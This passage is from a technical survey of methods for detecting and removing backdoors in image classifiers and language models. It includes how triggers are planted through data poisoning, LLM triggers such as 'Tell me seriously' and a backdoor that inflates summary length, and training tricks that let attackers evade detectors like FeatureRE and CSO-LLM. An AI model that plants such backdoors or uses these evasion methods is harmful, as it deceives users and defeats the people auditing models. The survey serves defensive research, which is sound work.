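ABS flagged none of the clean models, so its low counts for the last two triggers come from missed backdoors. Of the three older scanners, it did best on filters, as expected, since it searches for them separately. It missed almost all the input-aware backdoors. Those models may well have had compromised neurons, but ABS can make little use of a neuron if no pixel change shared across inputs activates it.

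### Whether an approximate trigger still works

With the input-aware trigger and the warp, the attacker has trained the model to reject rough matches, so a slightly wrong warp or a trigger taken from another picture usually gets the correct label. A defender therefore can't rely on a rough match here, even if one was often good enough for a white square.

The encoder's noise gives more mixed results when moved between images. Li, Li and colleagues took the noise made for one randomly chosen test image and added it to another. The attack then succeeded only 23.3% of the time on ImageNet but 98.1% of the time on a face-recognition task with 100 people. They suggest that faces share most of their features, so a trigger made for one face also works on others.

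The face result means that a good shared trigger existed. Borrowed noise works on 98.1% of pairs, so the noise from at least one image must work on about 98% of the others. Neural Cleanse missed it, probably because the noise covers the whole picture and the search favours small masks. A search for a pattern to add to every pixel, like I-BAU's, would have been more likely to find it.

### I-BAU against changing triggers

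The best evidence that an approximation can still work comes from repairing backdoored models. Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on the warp and the input-aware trigger, although the single δ that I-BAU adds to inputs can't represent either one. Wang, Mei and colleagues later repeated both tests with a much smaller clean set. All figures are for CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Tested by | Clean images | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
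|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp | Zeng and colleagues | 5,000 | 99.6% | 10.8% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
| Warp | Wang, Mei and colleagues | 100 | 98.2% | 6.8% | 91.8% | 87.5% |
| Input-aware | Zeng and colleagues | 5,000 | 99.2% | 9.6% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| Input-aware | Wang, Mei and colleagues | 100 | 92.4% | 10.3% | 91.6% | 86.9% |

The two teams agree that I-BAU removes most of the backdoor. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points in the first team's tests but by more than four in the second's.

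The size of the clean set probably explains much of this. Wang, Mei and colleagues had 430 clean traffic-sign images, and I-BAU cut the warp's ASR to 0.9% but lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 91.7%. Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 images and other triggers in their own traffic-sign tests, and accuracy rose.

The settings also differed. Wang, Mei and colleagues ran I-BAU with its default settings, while Zeng and colleagues adjusted them for each attack. For the warp, they removed the size limit on δ and cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001. For the input-aware trigger, they rescaled the images and trained their own backdoored model. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, well below the 94.7% that Nguyen and Tran had reported, which may have made the model easier to repair.

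Neither team retrained a copy on clean images alone, so ordinary retraining may account for part of the improvement, though probably not all of it. Wang, Mei and colleagues also tried neural attention distillation, which relies on fine-tuning with clean images, using the same 100 images. It left ASRs of 27.5% for the warp and 34.0% for the input-aware trigger.

These results are for 32 × 32 pixel images and may not carry over to larger ones. On Tiny ImageNet, I-BAU failed even against a white square, and SAU failed against a warp.

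### FeatureRE: a fixed pattern inside the network

A trigger that varies in the pixels may have a constant effect deeper in the network. In the 100-pixel example, the model must detect whether the chosen pixel is white. If one neuron does this, it has the same activation for every triggered picture, whichever pixel the attacker painted. A mask and pattern can therefore describe the backdoor if the defender applies them to neurons instead of pixels.

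Wang, Mei and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of six backdoored CIFAR-10 models, including one with a warping trigger and one with an input-aware trigger. The neurons most involved in the backdoor had similar activations for most triggered images, whatever the images showed. FeatureRE searches jointly for such a set of neurons and an image transformation that activates them.

Let A be the part of the model up to that layer and B the rest, so that a = A(x) is the list of activations for a clean image x. The transformation F is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns an altered one, so it can make a different change to each picture. The mask m now selects neurons, and t is their average activation on the altered pictures. For each candidate label yₜ, the search minimises

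ℓ(B((1 − m) · a + m · t), yₜ)

over F and m. It overwrites the selected activations with t, leaves the others as they were for the clean image, and checks whether the model gives the candidate label. Without limits, it could simply overwrite everything, so there are three constraints:

- F(x) must stay close to x, measured by the average squared difference between their pixels.
- The selected activations must vary little from one altered picture to another.
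- The mask may cover at most 5% of the layer.

FeatureRE reports a backdoor if this replacement makes the model assign the candidate label to more than 80% of clean images. Across the main comparisons, it classified 93% of models correctly. In a smaller test of the encoder's noise on ImageNet, it detected four of five backdoored models and flagged none of the five clean ones.

The repair needs no retraining. Wang, Mei and colleagues reverse the sign of the selected activations whenever the model runs, so an activation of 8 becomes −8 and no longer supports the target label. This cut the warp's ASR to 0.04% and the input-aware trigger's to 0.38%, and lowered accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. In the same tests, I-BAU left ASRs of 6.8% and 10.3%. But the repaired model still contains the weights that the attacker trained, so the repair depends on the defender selecting the right neurons.

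FeatureRE assumes that the backdoor neurons determine the output regardless of the image's other features. An attacker who controls training can weaken that separation. Wang, Mei and colleagues added a term to the training loss that made the output depend on ordinary features even when the backdoor neurons were active. This lowered FeatureRE's detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, not far above guessing. The attack performed worse than an ordinary patch backdoor, with a clean accuracy of 87.4% compared with 94.3%, and an ASR of 93.7% compared with almost 100%.

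The method also became much less accurate with fewer than ten clean images per class. The published algorithm goes through pairs of source and target classes, which would be slow for a model with many labels.

### UNICORN: searching for the right representation

Four of the five researchers behind FeatureRE later tried a different route. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keep the idea of stamping a mask and pattern, but first convert the picture into another representation. A triggered image becomes

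x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

where φ converts the pixels, φ⁻¹ converts them back, and m and t are the mask and pattern in the new representation. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula.

Suppose the conversion φ replaces two neighbouring pixels with their sum and their difference, and the trigger sets the difference to 0.4 and leaves the sum unchanged. The pair 0.2 and 0.2 becomes 0.4 and 0, while the pair 0.9 and 0.1 becomes 0.7 and 0.3. The first pixel gets brighter in one picture and darker in the other, so no fixed patch would describe the trigger, but in the new representation it is a single masked number.

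The defender doesn't know which conversion the attacker's trigger needs, so UNICORN learns φ and φ⁻¹ as two neural networks while it searches for m and t. It requires the two networks to reproduce the original picture when no trigger is present, the mask to be small, and the triggered picture to look similar to the original. It also combines up to 10% of a triggered picture's internal features with the remaining features of other, clean pictures, and requires the mixture to still produce the target label. This test is meant to exclude transformations that produce the label without using the backdoor.

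Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the triggers UNICORN reconstructed had an average success rate of 95.6%. The attacks included a patch, a blended picture, stripes, three photo filters, a warp and a reduction in the number of colour levels. Reese and colleagues call UNICORN a "robust solution" partly because of that success rate. But the search optimises for success rate, which doesn't measure how many backdoored models UNICORN identifies or how well a defender can repair them.

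The eight attacks also don't include input-aware triggers or the encoder's noise. UNICORN could represent these only if a reversible conversion turned them into one fixed pattern, and the input-aware generator is trained to keep triggers from being that similar. UNICORN also relies on the backdoor features overriding the others, so the attack that weakened FeatureRE could weaken it too.

### BTI-DBF: setting the ordinary features aside

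FeatureRE and UNICORN search for the backdoor's features directly, and must repeat the search for each candidate label. BTI-DBF, introduced in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), starts from the features that the model needs for its normal work and treats the rest as the likely place for a backdoor.

*BAN* (2024), a later paper on backdoor detection, sets out the first step. If g(x) is the list of internal features for a clean image, h is the rest of the network and y is the correct label, BTI-DBF looks for the feature mask m that minimises

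ℓ(h(g(x) · m), y) − ℓ(h(g(x) · (1 − m)), y)

The first step searches for a feature mask such that the model classifies clean images correctly from the features the mask keeps and incorrectly from the rest. The second step searches for changes to those images that barely change the kept features and shift the others as far as possible. Neither step uses a target label, so the defender doesn't need a separate search for each label.

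The defender can then retrain the model on the altered images with their correct labels, which is ordinary unlearning, or remove the trigger from each input before the model sees it. In BTI-DBF's tests on a model with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, once with a patch and once with a warp, both defenses reduced the ASR to 5% or less and lowered clean accuracy by less than 3%.

However, the first step doesn't limit the size of the mask, so the mask can keep every feature. The model then classifies the image correctly from the full set and can't recognise anything from the empty remainder. This satisfies both parts of the formula without separating any features. *BAN* reports that BTI-DBF drifts towards a mask full of ones, and corrects this by replacing the first step with one that keeps the mask small.

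Triggers spread across the picture are also still hard to reconstruct. *REFINE* (2025) describes a test on two CIFAR-10 models in which BTI-DBF recovered a patch well, but its reconstruction of a blended trigger was very different from the real one. A network trained with such a reconstruction to clean inputs can damage the picture's ordinary features and leave most of the trigger in place.

*REFINE* replaces trigger reconstruction with model reprogramming, which changes how the suspect model is used but not its weights. It trains a network to transform every input heavily enough to disrupt a trigger, and reassigns the model's outputs to labels so that the transformed inputs are still classified correctly. The defender doesn't have to guess whether the trigger is a patch, a warp or a pattern made for each picture. But the defender also has no trigger to inspect and no target label to report,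 and must run the extra network on every input for as long as the model is in use.

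## When the trigger is an object, a scene or a natural feature

A backdoor trigger can be a feature that some photographs already have, so an attacker doesn't have to edit any images. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) uses the 30 pictures of green cars in CIFAR-10, for example. If an attacker relabels them as birds before training, the model learns to classify green cars as birds. Anyone who photographs a green car then activates the backdoor, even unintentionally.

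"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" describes an attack on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and a server combines the results. The triggers included racing stripes on cars (21 images) and a striped wall behind cars (12 images). An attacker who wants more control over when the backdoor activates can choose an object that only they own, such as a special hat.

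Because these features are so rare, mislabelling them hardly affects clean accuracy. A random clean set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images would contain two or three green cars, and a backdoored model would probably misclassify them. But a model with 85% accuracy would also get about 750 other images wrong, so the defender would have no reason to notice these few errors.

### Rare features, combinations and worn items

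In *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors like this in 14 image classifiers, using ordinary training. They relabelled green cars as frogs, plaid shirts as coats, and 8s on a blue background as 3s. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 83% and 100%. They also trained seven clean models.

Neural Cleanse didn't identify any of the backdoors. It passed 13 of the 14 backdoored models as clean and flagged the wrong label in the other. It also flagged three of the seven clean models. K-Arm passed seven backdoored models as clean, never found the right pair of source and target classes in the rest, and flagged three clean models.

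The trigger for a composite backdoor is a combination of ordinary things. One face-recognition model gave the attacker's label whenever two particular people appeared together, even if they looked different than in the poisoned photographs. Liu, Shen and colleagues explain that Neural Cleanse and ABS miss such backdoors because the trigger is as large as a normal object. They tested ABS on CIFAR-10 models in which a car combined with an airplane produced the label "bird". When they raised the limit on trigger size to 600 of the image's 1,024 pixels, ABS flagged all five backdoored models but also all 20 clean ones.

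An attacker can activate a backdoor in front of a camera by wearing an item that serves as the trigger. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with seven items and trained face-recognition models on the pictures, poisoning a quarter of the training images. The table shows the ASR in a 16-layer network and the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse flagged. The share is out of ten models, one for each target label.

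| Item | ASR | Models flagged by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 60% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 10% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 0% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 0% |
| White tape | 98% | 30% |
| Bandana | 98% | 0% |
| Earrings | 69% | not tested |

Earrings made a poor trigger because these models rely mainly on the centre of the face. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack success rate rose to 99%.

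Defences that check individual images also did badly. STRIP, which looks for triggers in inputs, caught between 11% and 41% of the triggered images, depending on the item. Spectral Signatures, which looks for poisoned images in the training data, found about 40% of them. Removing those images and retraining from scratch lowered the ASR by less than 2%.

### Why the search misses them

As Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) point out in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Neural Cleanse generates adversarial patches and treats small ones as triggers, because a large enough patch can make any image classifier give any label. A green car may fill 40% of a picture, but Neural Cleanse stopped detecting white-square triggers in small images before they covered even 20%. Covering 40% of the picture with features of an uninfected class would probably produce that class's label just as well, so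 the infected label doesn't stand out.

The search also works on pixels at fixed positions, so it can't represent an object. If one photograph shows a car on the left and another shows one on the right, a green patch on the left colors the car in the first photograph but only the road in the second. A striped wall is even harder to represent, because the stripes have to surround the car without covering it, so every picture needs a different mask.

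Most of Sun and colleagues' triggers also work on only one source class, which is already a problem for Neural Cleanse. But K-Arm can search pairs of classes and did no better, so the single source class can't be the whole explanation.

Trigger size doesn't fully explain what Neural Cleanse detects, since it never detected the tattoos in Wenger and colleagues' tests, which were about as small as the earrings. Images with worn items activated many of the same neurons as clean images, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. Wenger and colleagues suggest that real objects, unlike digital patterns, resemble features the network already recognises. The overlap in neurons defeated Activation Clustering, another defence they tested, which relies on poisoned images activating different neurons from clean ones. It would probably also make neurons that respond only to the trigger harder to find.

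### Approximating an object

An imitation of the object can activate the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues poisoned some models with digitally added sunglasses and bandanas, and real ones then activated the backdoor about as well as the digital ones. Attackers can now make more convincing imitations. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes an attack that uses an image-editing model to add sunglasses to people in existing photographs.

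A defender could use the same tool for unlearning, by adding sunglasses to clean photographs and retraining the model on them with the correct names. But they would have to guess the object and perhaps its colour. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) found in *Color Matters* that switching masks and sunglasses between black and white significantly changed the attack success rate, even when the object, its position and the amount of poisoning stayed the same.

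I-BAU doesn't require a guess about the trigger, and it left a low ASR in the one model with a semantic trigger that Zeng and colleagues tested. That result may not carry over to other semantic triggers, such as green cars. I-BAU's usual size limit lets its search raise the green value of every pixel by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the search could tint a whole picture green. But if the tint affects only cars, it causes errors on at most a tenth of the images. Because the search maximizes the average loss, it would probably find an ordinary weakness that affects many classes instead.

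### Triggers that need an innocent feature

An attacker can also make a simple trigger work only under certain conditions. In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as the administrator if they wear sunglasses and smile. Sunglasses without a smile have no effect. They call this a horizontal class backdoor because the condition, smiling, occurs across all classes. In another example, an object detector fails to detect a person who wears a certain blue T-shirt in the rain. T-shirts with the same pattern in other colours don't work.

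Suppose 30 of a defender's 100 clean photographs show people smiling. Even the attacker's exact trigger works on only about 30% of the photographs, while Neural Cleanse looks for a change that works on 99%. That change has to affect the 70 unsmiling faces too, so it may be as large as the change needed for an uninfected label. ABS ranks neurons by their smallest effect on any image, so it would give a low score to a neuron that matters only for smiling faces.

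Ma and colleagues tested 11 defences, including Neural Cleanse, ABS, MMBD and neural attention distillation, and concluded that none was robust against this backdoor. Their trigger was a white square in a fixed position, which Neural Cleanse would normally find easily, so the condition must have caused the failure. They also report that existing defences can still detect composite backdoors. Liu, Shen and colleagues are less optimistic about this.

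A defender who suspected that the trigger works only on smiling faces could search for it using only those faces. The white square would then work on nearly every image, and Neural Cleanse should find it. But the condition could be anything that varies between images, such as the weather, the lighting or a facial expression, and the defender would have to run another full search for each guess.

### Finding the responsible neurons

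Sun and colleagues' own method, SODA, identifies the source and target classes before searching for a trigger. It builds on *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (2022), which describes how to find the neurons that cause a fault and adjust only their weights. That method reduced the attack success rate of ordinary backdoors from over 98% to less than 1%.

SODA runs clean images through the model and adds 1 to the activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer, one neuron at a time. For each neuron, it records how much each label's logit changes on average. If the layer feeds directly into the logits, each change equals the weight connecting the neuron to the label.

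Each label now has a list of numbers showing how strongly every neuron affects it. If neurons for "green" and "wheels" together produce the label "frog", the list for "frog" should differ from the others. SODA therefore calculates the correlation between each label's list and the average of the others. In the model that misread 8s on a blue background as 3s, the correlation was 0.45 for the label 3 and at least 0.60 for every other label. The anomaly index for 3, calculated as in Neural Cleanse, was 4.4, and the next highest was 1.5.

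SODA finds the source class by checking which class's clean images already give the target label an unusually high logit. The average logit for "3" was 1.67 on images of 8s and 1.08 on images of 5s. Sun and colleagues treat the 8s as an outlier, but the anomaly index for the 8s is only 1.6 by the same formula, so this step was less certain than the previous one.

To repair the model, SODA takes up to 100 clean images of the source class and alters each one separately to raise the target label's logit, so the changes don't have to share a position or a shape. It then retrains the model on the altered images, with their correct labels, and on clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. The retraining adjusts only the weights connected to the responsible neurons and penalizes predicting the target label.

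SODA identified the right pair of classes in all 14 backdoored models and flagged none of the seven clean ones. Its repair lowered the ASR to 0% in every case and reduced accuracy by an average of two percentage points and at most 4.9. By comparison, neural attention distillation left the ASR above 50% in four models, and a method that prunes sensitive neurons removed only six of the 14 backdoors.

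The 0% figures are less precise than they look. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the reported success rates change in steps of a seventh or a sixth, so they probably come from about seven images of green cars and six of striped walls. Rare triggers make a backdoor hard to notice, but also leave few images for testing whether a repair worked.

Sun and colleagues tried to evade SODA by training a model so that its last hidden layer responded more uniformly to different images. SODA missed the backdoor only when this training had reduced the model's accuracy below 22%. They tested image classifiers whose backdoors each had one source class and one target class, so they did not test a semantic trigger that affects every class.

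### Triggers that nobody planted

Clean models also contain features that behave like triggers, such as the deer antlers that ABS sometimes finds. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so some models learn to treat antlers as very strong evidence of a deer. Liu and colleagues report that for two of 20 clean CIFAR-10 models of one design, ABS built a "trigger" that worked on 80% of images.

Liu, Shen and colleagues found another example in a clean, publicly available ImageNet model. A patch of 25 × 25 pixels that looked like the eye and beak of a junco, a small bird, made the model classify 78% of its hummingbird pictures as juncos. In a clean TrojAI model, two classes of blue octagonal signs differed only in a small symbol at the centre, so copying that symbol was enough to change the label.

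Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. Their example is a model that learns to associate cows with grass because its training pictures always show them together. Their TrojAI report covers natural trojans in two parts, one on finding candidate weaknesses in traditional networks and probing them with patch attacks, and the other on large language models.

Reese and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to exploit a natural trojan as they could a planted one. Natural and planted trojans can also arise in much the same way. An attacker who relabels green cars and a careless data collector who photographs cows only on grass both teach the model a misleading association. A defender can detect this association in the model but can't tell whether anyone intended it.

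### Separating planted features from natural ones

Liu and colleagues suggested checking whether a reconstructed trigger also appears in clean images of the target class. EX-RAY, a method by Liu, Shen and colleagues, makes a similar comparison inside the network. If a trigger makes the network classify hummingbirds as juncos through the same features that normally distinguish the two birds, the trigger is probably natural.

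EX-RAY first looks for the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes. Let g(x) be the activations in one layer, h the rest of the network, and M a mask with a value from 0 to 1 for each neuron. For an image v of the source class and an image t of the target class, the mask must satisfy both

h((1 − M) · g(v) + M · g(t)) = target class

h((1 − M) · g(t) + M · g(v)) = source class

EX-RAY requires that swapping the selected activations between the two images swaps their labels. The swap must work in both directions because a trigger can also work by hiding features of the source class, and a mask found in only one direction may miss those features.

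It then finds a second mask in the same way, this time between clean images of the source class and the same images with the reconstructed trigger. Finally, it measures how much the two masks overlap. Take four invented neurons:

| Neuron responds to | Hummingbird and junco | Natural trigger | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Eye | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wing | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
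| Purple polygon | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

For each neuron, EX-RAY takes the smaller of the two mask values. It adds these up and divides by the smaller of the two masks' totals. The natural trigger's overlap is (0.9 + 0.8) / 1.8, or 94%, and the planted trigger's is 0.1 / 1.4, or 7%. EX-RAY counts a trigger as natural if its overlap is above a chosen threshold. Because the search can find different masks for the same features, EX-RAY also checks whether each mask works in place of the other.

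Liu, Shen and colleagues used EX-RAY to filter the triggers that ABS had found:

| Models | Backdoored, flagged by ABS | Still flagged after EX-RAY | Clean, flagged by ABS | Still flagged after EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| TrojAI round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| TrojAI round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
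| CIFAR-10, composite | 5 of 5 | 5 | 20 of 20 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, reflection | 5 of 5 | 5 | 17 of 20 | 3 |

In the reflection attack, the trigger is a faint reflection of another picture, as if someone had taken the photograph through glass. EX-RAY made ABS usable against large triggers like this, but the results are preliminary because there were only five backdoored models of each kind.

EX-RAY removed at least 78% of the false alarms in every TrojAI test, but it also discarded some real detections, including 56 of the 254 backdoored models that ABS had found in the second round. In the third round, the loss reached 30% for photo filters. A defender who would rather reject a good model than accept a backdoored one may prefer to inspect the discarded triggers by hand.

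Some of these mistakes are hard to avoid. In one backdoored model, the attacker's trigger was a red polygon, and the source and target classes differed mainly in whether the sign had a red or a white border. Because the trigger shared the feature that distinguished the classes, EX-RAY classified it as natural. EX-RAY also wrongly reported a backdoor in a clean model with two nearly identical classes, where almost any small change could turn one into the other.

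EX-RAY detected Sun and colleagues' semantic backdoors much better than Neural Cleanse or K-Arm did. It put the probability of a backdoor above 60% for nine of the 14 backdoored models, and no higher than 47% for any of the seven clean models. The other five backdoored models scored below 50%, including both models for sign-language letters, whose triggers were good lighting and poor lighting.

### Whether to remove natural triggers

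Removing a natural trigger lowers accuracy more than removing a planted one, and the repair is less thorough. Liu, Shen and colleagues applied unlearning to five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models, giving each the same retraining budget, and then searched for triggers again. A larger trigger after the repair means that the weakness is harder to exploit.

| Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Trigger size before | Trigger size after |
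|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 88.7% | 85.9% | 25.8 | 60.2 |
| Planted | 86.4% | 85.4% | 19 | 97 |

This is expected, because a white square carries no useful information about an ordinary photograph, and a model loses little by ignoring it. Antlers, however, are real evidence of a deer, so a model that gives them less weight will fail to recognize some deer.

Liu, Shen and colleagues regard natural triggers between similar classes as inevitable and think users should tolerate them. They suggest that developers publish measurements of how similar a model's classes are, so that users know which labels are easy to confuse. If a natural trigger connects two classes that look nothing alike, they attribute it to an excess of some feature in the training data and recommend improving the data.

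The decision to unlearn a feature should also depend on whether it belongs to the object. Grass is not part of a cow, and a model that relies on it to recognise cows will make mistakes even without an attacker, so the defender should try to remove that association. Training on photographs of cows in barns and on roads would do this more directly than training on a reconstructed patch of grass. Beaks and antlers are part of the animal, so they are worth unlearning only if someone could benefit from fooling the model, for example by wearing a printed patch in front of a camera. To unlearn antlers, the defender should retrain on images of frogs with antlers stamped on them, labelled as frogs, alongside plenty of ordinary deer. Accuracy for deer should be checked separately, because an average over ten classes would hide most of any drop.

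## When the input is text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. A trigger in text may be a rare token such as "mb", an ordinary phrase such as "Tell me seriously", or something with no fixed wording, such as a writing style. A trigger search designed for pixels can't be applied unchanged to any of these.

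### Why the image search breaks down

Neural Cleanse can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the target label becomes more likely, but a defender can't make a word slightly more like "seriously". The defender can instead use the gradient to adjust the word's embedding, whose numbers vary smoothly, but the result usually matches no word. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, "plot" is at (4, 0), "actor" is at (0, 4), and the model gives the target label when the product of the two numbers is above 3. The search may settle at (2, 2), where the product is 4 but there is no word. The nearby words, "plot" and "actor", both have a product of 0, so neither produces the target label.

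Trying every sequence of real tokens instead would take far too long. With a vocabulary of 150,000, there are about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 107 years.

Words that legitimately indicate a label also make triggers harder to find. Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review can make a clean model classify it as positive, much as adding a wing to an image can make a clean classifier label it an airplane. A search that ranks words by their effect on the label will therefore return many ordinary words of praise.

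A model that generates text has no short list of target labels to check. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a target output seven tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the defender would have to consider about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible outputs and run a separate trigger search for each.

An approximate trigger often works for text, as it does for images. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to respond to a five-token trigger and then tried random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model usually responded to three or more tokens, while the backdoor in Phi-4-mini was harder to activate. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words, and other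 positions in the prompt, also activated planted backdoors.

### Early searches for text classifiers

PICCOLO (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) searches among embeddings, so it can use gradients, and the candidates don't have to be real words during the search. Li and colleagues, whose method comes next, point out that PICCOLO's designers chose several of its settings by trial and error.

DBS, from the same year, gives each position in the trigger a mixture of words and gradually pushes the mixture towards one word. Suppose two words have scores of 2 and 1. An ordinary softmax, the function that turns scores into shares, gives them 73% and 27%. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" of 0.2 first changes the shares to 99.3% and 0.7%. Lowering the temperature step by step lets the search begin with smooth gradients and finish close to a real word. But neither method has a way to exclude the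 compliments.

### CSO-LLM: penalising honest words

*CSO-LLM* (June 2026) adapts Class Subspace Orthogonalization, which stops a search for image triggers from using a class's own features, to language models that answer with one of a fixed set of labels. Li and colleagues trained a small model to judge film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative reviews and labelled those positive. The trigger worked on every test review, and the model's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 90.9%, compared with 92% for a model without the backdoor.

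For each of about 30,000 tokens z, they added the token to clean negative reviews and measured

M(z) = average of (probability of "negative" − probability of "positive")

A lower M means a stronger push towards the target label. The best single token was "Effective", at 0.241. The real trigger word "seriously" scored 0.798 and ranked 830th. With two labels, these scores mean that "Effective" raised the average probability of "positive" to 38%, while "seriously" alone got it to only 10%. The full phrase also ranked low, at 1,892nd among three-token candidates.

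Excluding words that the model classifies as positive by themselves would probably remove the trigger along with ordinary positive words. The poisoned model gave the trigger, "seriously", at least a 98% probability of being positive.

The penalty looks at how a word changes the model instead. Let φ(x) be the internal features for a negative review x, and x′ a genuinely positive review. Then

C(z) = average cosine similarity between φ(x + z) − φ(x) and φ(x′) − φ(x)

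The first difference is the direction in which the candidate moves the review, and the second is the direction towards real positive reviews. A compliment moves the review roughly the way real praise would. The trigger gets the same label by another route, and the full phrase even moves the features slightly away from the positive reviews. The search then ranks candidates by M + λC, with λ at 50 in this example:

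| Word | M | Rank by M | C | M + 50C | Rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 1 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 2,354 |
| adept | 0.371 | 3 | 0.368 | 18.8 | 4,350 |
| MUST | 0.422 | 5 | 0.213 | 11.1 | 724 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 7 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 830 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 2 |

The published figures aren't entirely consistent, because "MUST" has a better total than "infectious" but a worse rank. But the jump from 830th to 2nd is much too large for this to matter.

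To build a phrase, the search keeps the 20 best single tokens, tries adding every other token to each of them in every order, and again keeps the best 20. It stops when another token improves the score by less than 5%. If the model has five or more labels, the method then applies the same statistical test as MMBD. If it has fewer, the method flags the model when the average margin of the five best triggers exceeds 0.9, so it also works on two-label models, where the anomaly index can't be used.

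The method also needs a value for λ and a layer at which to measure φ. Li and colleagues choose both by planting their own backdoor, with the trigger "nb cf", in copies of the suspect model and checking which settings let the method find it. The defender therefore doesn't need other models already known to be clean or backdoored.

#### Detection and recovery

The main tests used "Tell me seriously" and "mb" as triggers, with ten backdoored models for each version of the attack and ten clean models for each task. A detection counts only if the method also names the right target label. The table sums the results for Qwen3-4B on a seven-topic question task and Flan-T5-small on a two-label sentiment task.

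| Method | Seven topics: backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Sentiment: backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real tokens | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 |
| CSO-LLM, embeddings | 35 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 71 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| Real tokens, no penalty | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 80 | 10 of 10 |
| DBS | 15 of 40 | 9 of 10 | 21 of 80 | 7 of 10 |
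| PICCOLO | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 54 of 80 | 0 of 10 |

Without the penalty, the search flagged every clean model and never identified the right target. With a simpler penalty, which compared the movement with the features of positive reviews rather than with the direction towards them, the search found 23 of the 40 seven-topic models and flagged five of the ten clean ones.

On the seven-topic task, the search with the penalty recovered 55 of the 60 tokens in the planted phrases. Without the penalty it recovered 13, while PICCOLO recovered 3 and DBS recovered 1. The search found the rare token "mb" every time with or without the penalty, so a rare token is easy to recover.

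Recovering the trigger is slow. On a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and two labels, searching over real tokens took 1,400 minutes (more than 23 hours) on one GPU. Searching embeddings instead took 20 minutes but can't identify the trigger. A defender with many models to check could run the fast search on all of them and the slow one only on the models flagged.

An attacker can hide from the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. CSO-LLM still found all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". That backdoor is less secret, though, because positive words that nobody planted also trigger it. Twenty such words had a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models trained on "Tell me seriously". ONION, a filter that removes words that make a text less predictable, also removed both words of the trigger.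 It can't catch "Tell me seriously", so a defender needs the search to find phrases like that.

### Triggers that lengthen the answer

In October 2026 the same group studied models that generate free-form text. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a summary much longer than the user asked for. Users often pay by the token, so the attack costs them money even though the summary is accurate. Poisoning 2% of the requests for short summaries was enough for the trigger to make summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times as long and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times as long.

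The attacker's target here is the length of the answer rather than a particular text, so the defender can search using a single number. The search scores each phrase by how much it lengthens the answers, minus a penalty for moving the model's features in the direction of a genuine request for detail. Without the penalty, the top candidates were words like "Expanded" and "extensively", which also lengthen the answers of clean models. With the penalty, "seriously" rose from 150th to 7th.

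Both versions of the search found nearly all the backdoored models, but the version without the penalty wrongly flagged 66 of 80 clean models, while the penalised version flagged 13. The penalised search also recovered 88% of the tokens in the trigger "Tell me seriously", compared with 36% without the penalty.

Li and colleagues also unlearned the backdoor. They inserted each recovered trigger into 150 clean examples with short summaries and 150 with long ones, left the correct summaries unchanged, and briefly retrained the model. They then tested it with the attacker's real trigger. Retraining reduced triggered summaries from 164–727% of their normal length to 100–114%. As with a white square, the recovered trigger didn't have to match the original perfectly.

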